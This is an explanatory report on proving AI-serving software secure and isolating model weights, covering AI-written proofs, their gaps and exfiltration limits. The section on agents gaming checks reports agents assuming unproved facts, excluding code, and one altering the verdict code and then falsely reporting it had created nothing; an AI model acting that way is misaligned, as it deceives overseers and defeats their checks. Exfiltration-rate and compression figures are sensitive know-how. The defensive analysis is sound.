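| Project | Author of the proof | Size of the program | Lines of proof | Ratio |
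|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | People | About 5,000 lines | 42,000 | 8 per line |
| seL4, 2009 | People | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 to 200,000 | 19 to 23 per line |
| xv6 | Mostly AI agents | 6,657 lines, or 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million | 240 per line, or 183 per instruction |
| Anthropic and Theorem, typical program | AI agents | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | 33 per instruction |
| Anthropic and Theorem, cJSON | AI agents | 391 lines of C | 630,000 | 1,600 per line |

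The cJSON library, which reads a common data format, has the most extreme ratio of proof length to source code. The library has only 391 lines, but its proof is about as long as the study's typical proof, which suggests that most of the proof is about other code. The agent also has to reason about the fuzz test, parts of the C library and the added memory checks, which are all part of the program. Proof length per instruction is therefore a better measure for proofs about machine code.

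By that measure, the xv6 proof is more than five times as long as a typical one from the Anthropic study. The difference is plausible, since the xv6 proof covers eight cores, several devices and power failures, and proves much more than the absence of crashes. The xv6 figure also includes the general framework and the proofs about programs that run on the kernel.

A long proof isn't necessarily a problem, because nobody has to read it. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that people used to structure their proofs carefully so that they could repair them after the code changed. With enough automation, an agent could write a new proof instead. Length still matters if it makes the checker run out of time or memory.

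The savings in human labour vary widely. A talk from Lean (2026) describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey worked with Claude to verify part of the compiler for Move, a programming language for blockchains. The work took him 27 working days, four to five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but Sergey still had to supply new proof strategies.

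The xv6 result suggests a larger saving in labor. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on all 102 days, they spent less than seven person-months on a kernel almost as large as seL4, whose correctness proof took about 20 person-years. That would be a speed-up of about 35 times. But the theorems are different, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich had better tools to start from, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference.

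Computing also adds to the cost. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that a model reads or writes, and an agent uses tokens on every failed attempt as well as on the final proof. Lim and colleagues list reducing the token cost among the main improvements that the Anthropic method still needs, along with reusing proofs about code that several programs share.

### How the cost grows with size

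For proofs written by people, labour seems to grow with the square of the amount of code. The AI projects do not yet show whether the same is true for agents, because they differ in what they proved and how. The answer makes an enormous difference to what is possible. Starting from xv6, the length of a proof for a larger system would be:

| System | Lines of code | Proof if length grows in proportion to code | Proof if length grows with its square |
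|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | 6,657 | 1.6 million lines | 1.6 million lines |
| KVM, the part of Linux that separates virtual machines | 150,000 | 36 million | 810 million |
| All of Linux | 40 million | 9.6 billion | 58 trillion |

Claude wrote about 180 million lines in a few weeks for the Anthropic study. A proof for KVM would need between 0.2 and 4.5 times that many, so length alone no longer makes it infeasible. A proof for Linux would need at least 53 times that many, or about 320,000 times under the quadratic rule.

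But Claude's 180 million lines belong to 239 separate proofs that don't have to fit together. Covering twice as many independent libraries takes about twice the work, however the work grows with the size of a single program. In a kernel, one new invariant can affect the proof of every operation. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can verify many small programs, but much weaker evidence that they can verify a large one.

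The same study could help to answer the question. Researchers could plot the length of each proof, or preferably the number of tokens Claude used to produce it, against the number of instructions in the program. If doubling the number of instructions roughly quadrupled the number of tokens, the quadratic rule would hold for agents too. Researchers would have to include the failed attempts, which a plot of proof length would leave out because they produced no finished proof. If the programs that Claude could not prove tend to be large, plotting only the successes would make growth look slower than it is.

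### What AI serving software would need

The vLLM flaw from February 2026 shows what these methods could do for an inference server now. The overflow was in an image decoder, which is a typical target for fuzz tests. If a fuzz test had called the faulty function in the right way, an agent trying to prove the absence of crashes would have found the overflow. The proof would not have caught the other weakness, an error message that reveals a memory address, because the message doesn't cause a crash, but removing the overflow alone would still have broken the exploit chain.

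A complete inference server is much harder to verify. It handles many requests at once, loads libraries as it runs and sends work to accelerators. The Anthropic and Zellic proofs cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code. None of the projects here models an accelerator.

Much of vLLM is also written in Python, which makes the Python interpreter part of its trusted computing base. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents translate functions of the standard interpreter into Lean and prove theorems about the translations. By November, 4,071 functions, or 16% of the interpreter, had passed review by a second agent. The work produced 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. However, the theorems apply to the Lean translations, which are checked against the real interpreter only by testing each function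 on tens of thousands of inputs. A rare difference between a translation and the original function could therefore hide a flaw.

Drivers have received even less attention. The xv6 proof includes drivers for a disk and a serial port, both simple devices. The company Runtime Verification has proved a property of one part of Binder, an Android driver that handles messages between programs. The verified part decodes incoming data, which an attacker may control. To verify an accelerator's driver, a team would first need an exact description of how the accelerator responds to every command, and in most cases only the manufacturer could supply it.

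An owner who wants to use AI-written proofs today would do best to start with image decoders, file readers and cryptographic handshakes. These components receive data directly from outsiders, can often run in a single thread, and are close in size to programs that agents have already verified.

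## What a proof does not cover

An attacker can still steal the weights through a verified image decoder or cryptographic handshake. The proof shows that the program meets its specification on a model of the machine. The attacker can exploit anything the specification leaves out, inaccuracies in the model, unproved code, or an error in the tools that checked the proof.

### Specifications that are wrong or too weak

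*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes 77,700 lines of security software, almost all written by AI agents in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for proof. The automatic prover accepted all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but the software still contained defects.

One bug was in an implementation of FrodoKEM, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. The program packs a message into a table of numbers, and it always put two bits in each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. It therefore gave the right results on the official test values for that version, and only the test values for the larger versions exposed the bug.

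The other mistake was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Both sides calculate their encryption keys from four items in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The opening handshake does not depend on that order, so it appeared to work. The first encrypted message failed when the agent's program communicated with OpenSSH, which other people had written. If the agent had tested its program only against a second copy, both copies would have calculated the same wrong keys, and the test would have passed.

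Philipp's overview of the project shows that the proofs of both programs covered only the absence of run-time errors, such as overflows. The specification did not mention packing or the order of the items, so it was too weak rather than wrong, though he describes the FrodoKEM case as a correct proof of a wrong specification. Neither defect, as he describes them, lets an attacker in, but a defect that did could have passed the prover in the same way.

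A fuller specification helps only if it is right, and an agent that misreads a standard may repeat the mistake in the specification. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish specifications that a prover can use directly. Until they do, the best remedy is for people to compare the specification with the standard and test the program against official test values and separately written programs.

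The comparison takes skill. According to Böhme, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a full week to understand seL4's correctness proof well enough to prepare two lectures on it. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) makes the similar point that the value of Lean proofs of new attacks on ciphers depends heavily on how the theorem is worded.

Reviewers can also miss a requirement that nobody has written down. Android 9, released in 2018, had an image editor that hid the cropped part of a picture instead of deleting it. A recipient of a cropped photo of a credit card might have been able to recover the hidden part, and researchers did not report this until 2023. A proof that the editor displayed the right part of every picture would have been correct despite this flaw.

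### Models that leave something out

seL4's confidentiality proof uses a model in which a program cannot observe how long anything takes. About four years after that proof, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that relies on timing. A modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts executing that path before the branch is decided. If the branch depends on a secret, this early execution slightly changes the timing of later operations, and an attacker who measures it can infer the secret.

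Böhme counts Spectre as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee, although the proof is still valid for its model. To cover the attack, engineers would have to add timing to the model and a rule to the specification that secrets must not affect timing. They would then have to define that rule precisely. Böhme notes that a ban on speculative execution that depends on secrets would address Spectre, but that Meltdown, a related attack, would need another rule about the processor's cache. Optimisations in future chips may require more rules.

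Where no such proof exists, testers can measure running times. Philipp's agents had to pass timing tests on several of their cryptographic programs, though he calls the results validated rather than proved.

A model of a programming language can also omit things that matter to an attacker. Suppose the gatekeeper overwrites a password with zeros after checking it. No later instruction reads the zeros, so the compiler may remove the overwrite. The password then remains in memory, but a proof that the compiler preserves the program's behaviour still holds because the program's output is the same. Böhme cites D'Silva and colleagues, who identified several common optimisations that are provably correct but can weaken security.

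Engineers sometimes also assume a statement, called an axiom, without proving it. Kang and colleagues found that one of the axioms behind CompCert, the verified compiler, was false in practice, so the compiler could produce a program that calculated an unexpected result. A proof assistant can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so reviewers know which statements to try to prove or refute.

Bognar and colleagues examined two small processor designs with protected regions for sensitive programs, both of which other researchers had proved secure. They identified nine assumptions behind the proofs, including one that all components use the same key size, and found a successful attack through each. Before relying on a proof, an owner can likewise hire people to attack each of its assumptions.

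### Unproved code at the edges

A verified program relies on other code to read its input, store its data and communicate with the network, and engineers often leave that code unproved. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified distributed systems, in which several machines exchange messages to keep their data consistent, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The study found 16 bugs, most of them where verified code met unverified code. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) adds that the original descriptions of the systems' protocols did not cause the bugs.

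A few lines of code that a proof does not cover can make it worthless. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes proof-checking programs that AI agents wrote and verified. At first, the verification covered the decision to accept or reject a proof, but not the code that reported that decision. A test version with the accept and reject endings swapped still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it had rejected. The agents then extended the verification to cover the choice of ending. The code that prints the words remained unproved, so they recorded a digital fingerprint of it and had a tool reject any version that did not match.

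Two pieces of edge code can also interpret the same text differently. In Philipp's project, one program checked that another tool had translated a question correctly, and a second program checked the answer. A reviewing agent constructed a name that the two programs read differently, and the system certified a false result. The code had passed all the tests written by the agents that built it. They corrected the mismatch, compared how the two programs read a million random inputs and a million altered ones, and found no other mismatches.

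Testers can estimate how good the tests of edge code are by making small deliberate errors in the code and checking whether the tests catch them, a method called mutation testing. Philipp's reviewers made 18 such changes to a reader with no second version to compare it against. The agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led the system to accept a false claim. With 101 new tests, the agents caught all 18.

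### Checking tools that make mistakes

Many proofs depend on automatic solvers, which are much larger than the small checker in a proof assistant. If a solver finds a solution to a set of conditions, anyone can test it, but a security proof usually needs the solver to report that no solution exists, which leaves nothing to inspect.

A solver can support such an answer with a certificate, a list of steps that a simple program can follow. Take four conditions on two statements, *x* and *y*:

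1. At least one of *x* and *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. At least one of *x* and *y* is false.

The certificate needs two lines. The first is "*x* is true", with references to conditions 1 and 2. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, and condition 2 would fail. The second is "no solution exists", with references to the first line and to conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, and condition 4 fails. The checking program only follows the references and never searches, so it can be small enough to verify.

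For every kind of certificate but one, Philipp had AI agents write two checkers, one in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust that they verified with a tool called Verus. The two proofs depend on different tools, so a fault in one tool is unlikely to make both checkers accept the same false certificate. People and other agents review each specification, and Philipp then freezes it so the agents writing the program cannot change it. A *trust manifest* lists everything the user still has to trust.

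Verus relies on a solver called z3, so the agents used their checkers to certify the answers z3 gave while Verus verified the three checking programs and 17 small examples. All 3,726 answers passed, and certifying them took about as long on a laptop as the original verification. Two checkers confirmed 3,710 of the answers, but only one confirmed the other 16, because the agents had built only one checker that handles operations on individual bits. Since 95% of the answers came from verifying the three checking programs, and the examples were Philipp's own, this result does not show how well the method would work on other people's software.

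When the agents compared existing tools with their verified checkers and other independent methods, they found errors in several widely used tools. Three proof checkers accepted proofs of false claims. One read "010" as 8 because it treated a number that starts with zero as base eight, as some programming languages do. Four solvers, including z3, reported that no solution existed when one did, and a fifth produced a proof for a different problem from the one it was given. None of these errors affected Philipp's certified results. He reported most of them on 18 November 2026, and within three days the maintainers had fixed two of the three defects he had found in z3.

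A certificate does not show that the solver received the right query. Philipp knows of three errors in Verus that allow it to accept a false statement about an ordinary program. In each case, Verus sends z3 the wrong query and z3 answers it correctly, so the certificate is valid. His results are still protected because a checker that does not depend on Verus also accepts every certificate. An owner who wants the same protection needs two complete toolchains, each running from the program to the accepted proof.

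Philipp also planted defects to see whether the system would stop them. The verified programs stopped all 44 that they faced. The ordinary programs that enforced the agents' working rules let through 14 of 17. The failures had six causes:

- The guard on frozen specifications blocked changes made with editing tools but not changes made in other ways.
- The scan for skipped proofs ignored some files.
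- The same scan missed an instruction that was spread over two lines.
- Nothing rejected tests that could never fail.
- Nothing required the check on Verus's translation, which ran only because the agents had instructions to run it.
- Nothing protected the code that prints the verdict from a change that made it report success falsely.

The agents repaired all six, and the system then stopped every planted defect. But they had designed the repairs with those defects in mind, so the second test gives little evidence about whether the system would stop new ones.

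### AI agents that game the check

An agent rewarded for passing a check may find it easier to weaken the check than to prove the program correct. In Philipp's SPARK project, an agent that could not finish a proof told the prover to assume the missing facts and then reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp forbade the practice. The agent later excluded many pieces of code from the proof instead. Philipp could not ban exclusions, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to stay outside the proof.

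Other teams have seen similar behaviour. A model in the research system AlphaVerus learned to insert false assumptions, and another system, AutoVerus, rejected 12% of its candidate proofs as unsafe. When Philipp told agents to attack his own system, most refused or stopped. One altered the code that prints the verdict and said in its final report that it had created nothing.

His evidence does not distinguish cheating from honest mistakes, so the system has to guard against both. A proof assistant rejects invalid steps, so an agent can cheat only by changing the theorem, adding assumptions, interfering with the check, or giving a false report. Philipp's system therefore restricts changes to specifications and compares every assumption in the proofs with the trust manifest. A separate agent repeats all the checks on a clean copy, and nobody relies on the first agent's account.

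The guards run under the same user account as the agents they restrict, so an agent could disable them. An owner should run the final check on a separate machine that the agents cannot change. The agents that write the code and those that review it also use models from one family, so they may make the same mistakes, as the human programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Philipp suggests using a different family of models for one member of each pair.

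Even perfect guards would not stop an agent from adding behaviour that the specification allows. Philipp's theorem about one checker states only that whatever the checker accepts is true. A version of the checker that also copied its input to a hidden destination would still satisfy the theorem. A human reviewer has to notice that the specification does not forbid this.

### Cryptography that becomes weaker

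Security proofs for messaging software such as Signal's usually assume that nobody can break the cipher. If someone finds a way to break it, the theorem remains true but no longer shows that the messages are secure.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered that some of the internet's cryptographic protection is weaker than people had believed. The problem lies in the mathematics of the affected methods, so even a flawless program that uses them has it. The companies did not name the methods. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards from NIST, the US standards institute.

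Those standards also depend on unproved mathematical assumptions. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a separate result that week about the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Anthropic sees no practical attack but is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In July, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) had described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method also designed to resist quantum computers, and a better attack on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

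According to the joint statement, people come to trust a cipher when it survives repeated attempts to break it. This is evidence from searching, like the record of a program that many people have audited, and it has the same weakness, because years of failed attempts by human mathematicians reveal little about what a much better searcher will find.

The main remedy is to be able to replace a cipher quickly. The NSA (2026), which is responsible for protecting US national security systems, advises their owners to list everywhere they use cryptography and to buy equipment that can accept new methods. It warns that some chips have a built-in method for checking firmware signatures that may be impossible to update. If an attacker learned to forge those signatures, such a chip would accept altered firmware even if its signature-checking code had a complete proof, and the owner would have to replace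 the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

Replacing a broken encryption method does not protect encrypted data that an attacker has already recorded. If data must stay secret for a long time, its owner can encrypt it with two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

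New methods also need new verified programs, but these now take much less human time to produce. Philipp estimates that he spent about six hours supervising the agents that wrote FrodoKEM and proved it free of run-time errors. A junior developer needed about six weeks for comparable work.

### Whether the gaps can be closed

Böhme argues from such cases that every security guarantee is about a model, which always leaves something out. An attacker works on the real system and can exploit what the model omits, even though everything proved about the model remains true. Böhme therefore concludes that we must assume any sufficiently large software system contains exploitable flaws.

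Böhme's premises support a weaker conclusion, that no proof can exclude every possible attack on a physical machine, but they do not show that each omission from a proof allows an attack. For that stronger claim, he relies on past cases, and he chose cases in which an attack had succeeded. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. The theorem does not prevent engineers from proving the property for a particular program, as the seL4 team did. Böhme does not define "sufficiently large", so it is unclear whether his argument applies to a program as small as the gatekeeper.

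One reply is that engineers can name, measure and shrink each gap. Böhme largely agrees. He counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built, and he proposes a cycle for improving such proofs, in which engineers verify the system and then attack it. If an attack succeeds, they change the model or the specification to include the attack, repair the system and verify it again. They repeat this until nobody can find another attack.

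Most of the gaps in this section are easy to name in advance. An engineer can write down that the proof depends on an axiom, a solver, a cipher or a piece of unproved code. Even timing attacks had been known since the 1990s, although Spectre used a mechanism that the designers of processors had not guarded against. The gaps are harder to measure:

| Gap | What an owner can measure | What remains unknown |
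|---|---|---|
| Specification | How many deliberate errors in the program still pass verification | Requirements that nobody has thought of |
| Model of the machine | How often the model and a real machine disagree on test programs | Effects that the model does not include, such as timing |
| Unproved edges | How much unproved code there is, and how many deliberate errors its tests miss | Errors unlike the deliberate ones |
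| Checking tools | How many separately written checkers accept the proof | Mistakes that the checkers share |
| Gaming by agents | How many planted cheats get past the guards | Cheats that nobody has planted |
| Cryptography | How long experts and AI models have tried to break it | Mathematics that nobody has discovered |

Philipp's project shows what the measurement in the first row can achieve. His agents tested 492 small changes to verified code, and verification rejected 396 of them. An agent then sorted the other 96. Many were harmless, such as changes that made a checker reject more proofs than necessary. But five were in the code that reports the verdict, and through them the agents discovered that the proof did not cover that code.

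Böhme's cycle ends when attackers stop finding anything, so confidence about the remaining gaps comes from searching them, and the earlier auditing calculations apply. If a proof reduces *c*, the measure of complexity in those calculations, from 10 to 1, the defender needs a tenth as many hours for the same assurance. This holds only for gaps the defender has searched.

Böhme is therefore right that a proof never fully settles whether a real system is secure. But an owner can still become very confident about a particular system if the proof leaves only a short list of gaps and capable people and AI agents have attacked every item on it. Philipp's list is not yet short, even though his software only checks proofs. Besides the compilers and proof tools, its users have to trust about 15,000 lines of specifications and code, of which people have reviewed only about 5,000. The list for an inference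 server would also include an operating system, a Python interpreter, a driver and an accelerator, which is far too much for anyone to attack thoroughly.

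## Making the part that must be trusted small

The owner of an inference server has to trust many components because a flaw in almost any of them could expose the weights. If designers put the components in separate compartments, an attacker who takes over one gains little. Auditors and provers can then concentrate on the few parts that keep the compartments separate.

Suppose a server has a million lines of code, and a redesign leaves 10,000 of them in the trusted computing base. If *c*, the complexity term in the auditing formula, is proportional to the amount of code, the defender can get the same assurance with a hundredth of the searching. If the labour of proof grows with the square of the amount of code, the proof takes a ten-thousandth of the work. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* goes further, saying that advanced proof methods became "exponentially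 more difficult" to apply as software grew more complicated. The actual saving will probably be smaller, because the code that remains is often the most interconnected, as it was in seL4.

### A small kernel between large programs

A separation kernel does little more than give each program its own memory and processor time and pass messages along approved routes. seL4 can be used as one. A hypervisor does the same for virtual machines, each of which runs its own operating system.

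The image decoder in the vLLM flaw could run in its own compartment, with one route in for image files and one route out for pixels. An attacker who exploited the overflow would control the decoder, but the decoder couldn't read the weights or open a network connection. The attacker could still feed false pixels to the model and see other users' images. Starting a fresh copy of the decoder for each request would protect the other users. The program that receives the pixels must check them, but this is much easier than decoding an image. For example, a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with three bytes each must have exactly 3 million bytes.

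Separation does not protect against flaws in the kernel or in a program that needs the weights, such as the one that runs the model. Network cards and accelerators can also write directly to memory, so the processor has to restrict which parts each device can reach. Programs on the same chip may still leak secrets through timing.

SRI International (2025), a research institute with its own formal-methods programme, describes separation kernels as verified "almost routinely". That is optimistic for data centres, since the multicore version of the seL4 kernel still has no proof. But Parno (2026) reports in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon has used Verus to prove key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine correct. The engine helps to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Relying on those proofs also means trusting Verus, in which Philipp found errors.

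### Fewer features and fixed software

A server without any video code would have been safe from the vLLM flaw even before anyone knew that the flaw existed.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) applies this idea to a whole building. Comer and Young start from the losses the owner wants to prevent, list the steps of the data centre's work, and remove every step and feature the data centre can do without. They then define what each remaining controller must and must not do, and repeat the process. The result is a custom facility with fixed software, no networking, few staff and tight restrictions on what people can bring in. Its users have to accept delays and interruptions. Comer and Young see limited potential in the usual approach of adding security controls to general-purpose equipment.

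When software doesn't change between releases, testing accumulates on one version and a proof stays valid, but a newly discovered flaw remains until the next release.

The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al.) takes a less extreme approach and puts all systems that handle the most sensitive weights in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated networks that run only software the company has tested, signed and explicitly allowed. Research experiments that don't need direct access to those weights run elsewhere. An attacker inside an enclave can't simply start his own program, but he can still take over an approved one through a flaw. He may also be able to steal data by combining operations that are each allowed, and current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

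### Memory-safe languages and CHERI

Programmers can remove most memory errors by using a memory-safe language. In Rust, for example, the compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it, and the program checks each position in a buffer before reading or writing there. In ordinary Rust, a 65-character name would have stopped the gatekeeper program instead of overwriting its decision.

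If memory errors account for 70% of vulnerabilities, removing them could cut the searching required by about 70%. But Rust lets programmers switch off some checks in sections marked "unsafe", and programs in safe languages often call libraries written in unsafe ones. For example, much of vLLM is written in Python, which is also memory-safe, but a media library it used still had an overflow.

Rewriting every such library would take a long time. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, instead protects existing C programs after programmers recompile them, usually with small changes. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is just the address of some data. A CHERI pointer also carries the limits of the memory it may reach and a list of permitted operations. The processor checks both at every access. A hidden mark shows that the pointer is genuine, and the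 processor removes it if a program tries to forge or improperly alter the pointer.

A CHERI pointer to the gatekeeper's buffer would cover addresses *b* to *b* + 63, so the processor would stop the program when it tried to write to *b* + 64. By default, however, a pointer's limits enclose a whole data structure. If the programmer had put the buffer and the yes-or-no decision in the same structure, the long name could still overwrite the decision unless the compiler set narrower limits.

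CHERI also needs software to stop programs from using old pointers to memory they have released. An attacker can still crash the program repeatedly. Neither CHERI nor Rust would detect the forgotten test password or the thief who uses an approved name. CHERI pointers take up twice as much memory as ordinary 64-bit ones, and the chips that support them have mostly been research prototypes and small embedded processors.

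### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A typical one has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no fibre in the other direction. Software cannot reverse the flow, whatever flaws it contains.

A diode that only lets data in prevents stolen data from leaving by that link, but an attacker can still send in malicious files and sabotage the machines. One that only lets data out blocks malicious files, but an already compromised program can transmit secrets through it. Since the receiver can't report missing data, the sender has to repeat messages or add information that lets the receiver repair them.

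*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) presents a formal argument that a one-way link reduces the threats to an AI terminal. The terminal runs its model locally and receives data by broadcast or through a diode, with no return path to any external network. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design. The design suits a person who sits at the terminal, but anyone who can open the machine may be able to reach the model.

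A service for remote users has to receive requests and send answers. Two diodes in opposite directions allow both, but the weights could then leave with the answers. All outgoing data still passes through one known point, where a simple device can limit its volume.

### How long it takes to copy out a trillion bytes

Weights are much larger than most secrets. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that current models can have trillions of parameters, which amount to terabytes of data. Suppose a model's weights take up 10¹² bytes and the outgoing link can carry at most 10⁷ bytes a day, or about 930 bits a second. Copying out the weights takes

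10¹² / 10⁷ = 10⁵ days, or about 270 years.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a limit holds whatever method the attacker uses. For the claim that nobody can steal the full weights over the network, the trusted computing base shrinks to the device that enforces the limit and the measures that close every other exit. The claim would hold even if the operating system, driver, Python interpreter and accelerator were all full of flaws.

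Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests cables that cannot carry data faster than the limit, and several independent counters of outgoing data, some made by different manufacturing processes in case the usual chips have a backdoor. It also proposes a building with a single entrance, thick walls, shielding against radio signals and searches of everyone who leaves. The limit must also account for information an attacker could hide in the timing of messages, which counting bytes would miss.

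The 270-year figure assumes that the attacker needs all 10¹² bytes. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief needs far fewer, because he can use a lot of computing power to restore the model afterwards. They compressed a small model to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they describe as a sixteenfold reduction, and its accuracy on a standard test fell by only 1.6% after retraining. They estimate that reductions of up to a hundredfold are feasible. The higher figures are less certain. Their most extreme estimate, 160-fold, comes from a 70-billion-parameter model for which they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well a restored model performed.

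They also assume that the defender has a fixed probability *p* of noticing the theft each day, so the thief remains unnoticed for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ. The table uses *p* = 0.1% and assumes that the thief controls all outgoing data.

| What the thief copies | Bytes | Time needed | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, uncompressed | 10¹² | 270 years | Practically zero |
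| All the weights, compressed 16 times | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 17 years | 0.2% |
| All the weights, compressed 100 times | 10¹⁰ | 2.7 years | 37% |
| A small file that adapts a public model to a special task | 10⁹ | 100 days | 90% |
| A summary of how the company trains its models | 10⁵ | 14 minutes | Over 99.9% |

An SL5 attacker is willing to spend years on an operation, so it may accept a theft that takes 2.7 years, although the model could be out of date by then. Redwood Research suggests regularly rearranging the weights in ways that don't change the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. The attacker may also have to hide the data in genuine answers, which leaves only part of the link's capacity for the theft. If the attacker could use 1% of that capacity, stealing weights compressed a hundredfold would again take 270 years.

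Partial theft may be enough when the valuable part is small, as with the adaptation file. Training secrets are smaller still. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include know-how among them, which an employee could pass on in conversation without using a network. An encryption key is typically only 32 bytes. If a company moves encrypted weights between sites on physical disks, as the SL5 draft requires for large transfers, a thief who has copied a disk needs only the key. The limit on outgoing data gives almost no protection against any of these thefts.

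It also does not stop an attacker from altering the model or reading users' conversations inside the data centre. Redwood Research mentions that an attacker could also leave the weights where they are and secretly use the model there.

### What the limit leaves for users

Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, or about 30,000 bytes, so a limit of 10⁷ bytes a day would serve only about 330 people. Compression can raise that number. If a weaker model outside the data centre predicts each next word, the stronger model inside needs to send only enough information to correct the prediction. At the compression rate Rinberg and colleagues achieved by adapting the weaker model to each topic, the same limit would serve roughly 7,000 people.

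They also tried a more extreme method, in which the weaker model drafts an answer and asks the stronger one ten yes-or-no questions about it, each answered with one bit. On problems that only stronger models had solved, the weaker model got 23% to 72% right on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But much of the improvement came from the weaker model checking its own work. When it answered its own questions, it got 19% right on one set of school maths problems, compared with 23% with the stronger model's help, and it did better without that help on a set of competition problems. The stronger model was also given the correct answers, which it would not have in real use.

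In its post, Redwood Research gave upload limits a 25% chance of cheaply making theft impossible without a breach of physical security, and a 60% chance of at least being a useful line of defence. It argued that a company's best model may generate about as many tokens over its lifetime as it has parameters, give or take a few orders of magnitude. The post's author is not a security expert, and made these estimates before Brown and colleagues showed how far a thief could compress the weights.

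The limit alone is unlikely to be strict enough for a public service with millions of users, so the defender can also check the answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)* estimates the probability that the stated model produced each token without tampering, and uses these estimates to calculate an upper bound on how much information an attacker could smuggle out in ordinary answers.

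### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) combines several of these methods in a design for an SL5 facility that runs models but does not train them. The facility is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms, and the data sent to and from users against theft and tampering.

The design strictly divides the system into parts, called realms, and uses data diodes to make links one-way. Formal verification covers the protocols that realms use to communicate. These protocols deserve the most careful proof because, if the partitions hold, an attacker who controls one realm can reach another only through them. In RAND's method, which it describes as running from concept to circuit, designers include only the features that the facility needs and use formal methods for the components that require the highest assurance.

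RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, but it now believes organisations can build these centres with proven technologies. The two views are compatible because a centre that only runs finished models on fixed software is much easier to secure than a whole AI company. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so the evidence so far concerns the individual technologies, not a working centre that skilled attackers have tried to break into.

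### Whether users will route around isolation

The main practical objection to isolation is that it makes work slower and less convenient, so people find ways around it. A researcher who waits days for approval to run an experiment may copy the weights to a more convenient machine, and if that copy is forgotten, the 270-year calculation no longer applies. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, mentions that researchers' own hardware and laptops sometimes still hold weights, though the speaker expects this to become less common. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists less secure copies and alternative ways of logging in among the means attackers use to bypass a security system altogether.

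OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) raises the related objection that nearly all the benefit of model weights to society comes from using them online. It also calls "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises involved in isolating connected systems. OpenAI prefers flexible isolation, in which AI systems can work without a connection to the internet or other untrusted networks, while administrators keep carefully designed access. It adds that this does not suit some uses, such as internet-facing tools.

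The criticism of the term "air-gapped" is fair. The SL5 draft applies it to its network, which can link several sites through encrypted connections, and to the Weight Enclaves, which code can enter and answers can leave. Engineers can avoid the ambiguity by stating which data may cross each boundary, in which direction and how fast, which they would need to do for a proof anyway.

One reply to the objection about convenience is that some customers already want isolation for their own data. *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) reports that air-gapped servers have become vital to some large users of AI. This shows that a market exists for services that accept such restrictions, though not that researchers inside an AI company would tolerate them.

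Designers can also place people and tools so that most work never has to cross the strictest boundary. Redwood Research proposes a separate area next to the data centre where approved researchers can use the model heavily, with its own limit on what leaves. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping tools that use a lot of data inside the enclave and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they cross the boundary. Comer and Young report that discussing users' needs in context settled several security disputes, and that security and usability can be balanced.

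Isolation may also become less of a burden as AI systems do more of the research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such research to become worth more to a leading AI company than serving customers. Agents can run experiments inside the isolated network and send out only short results.

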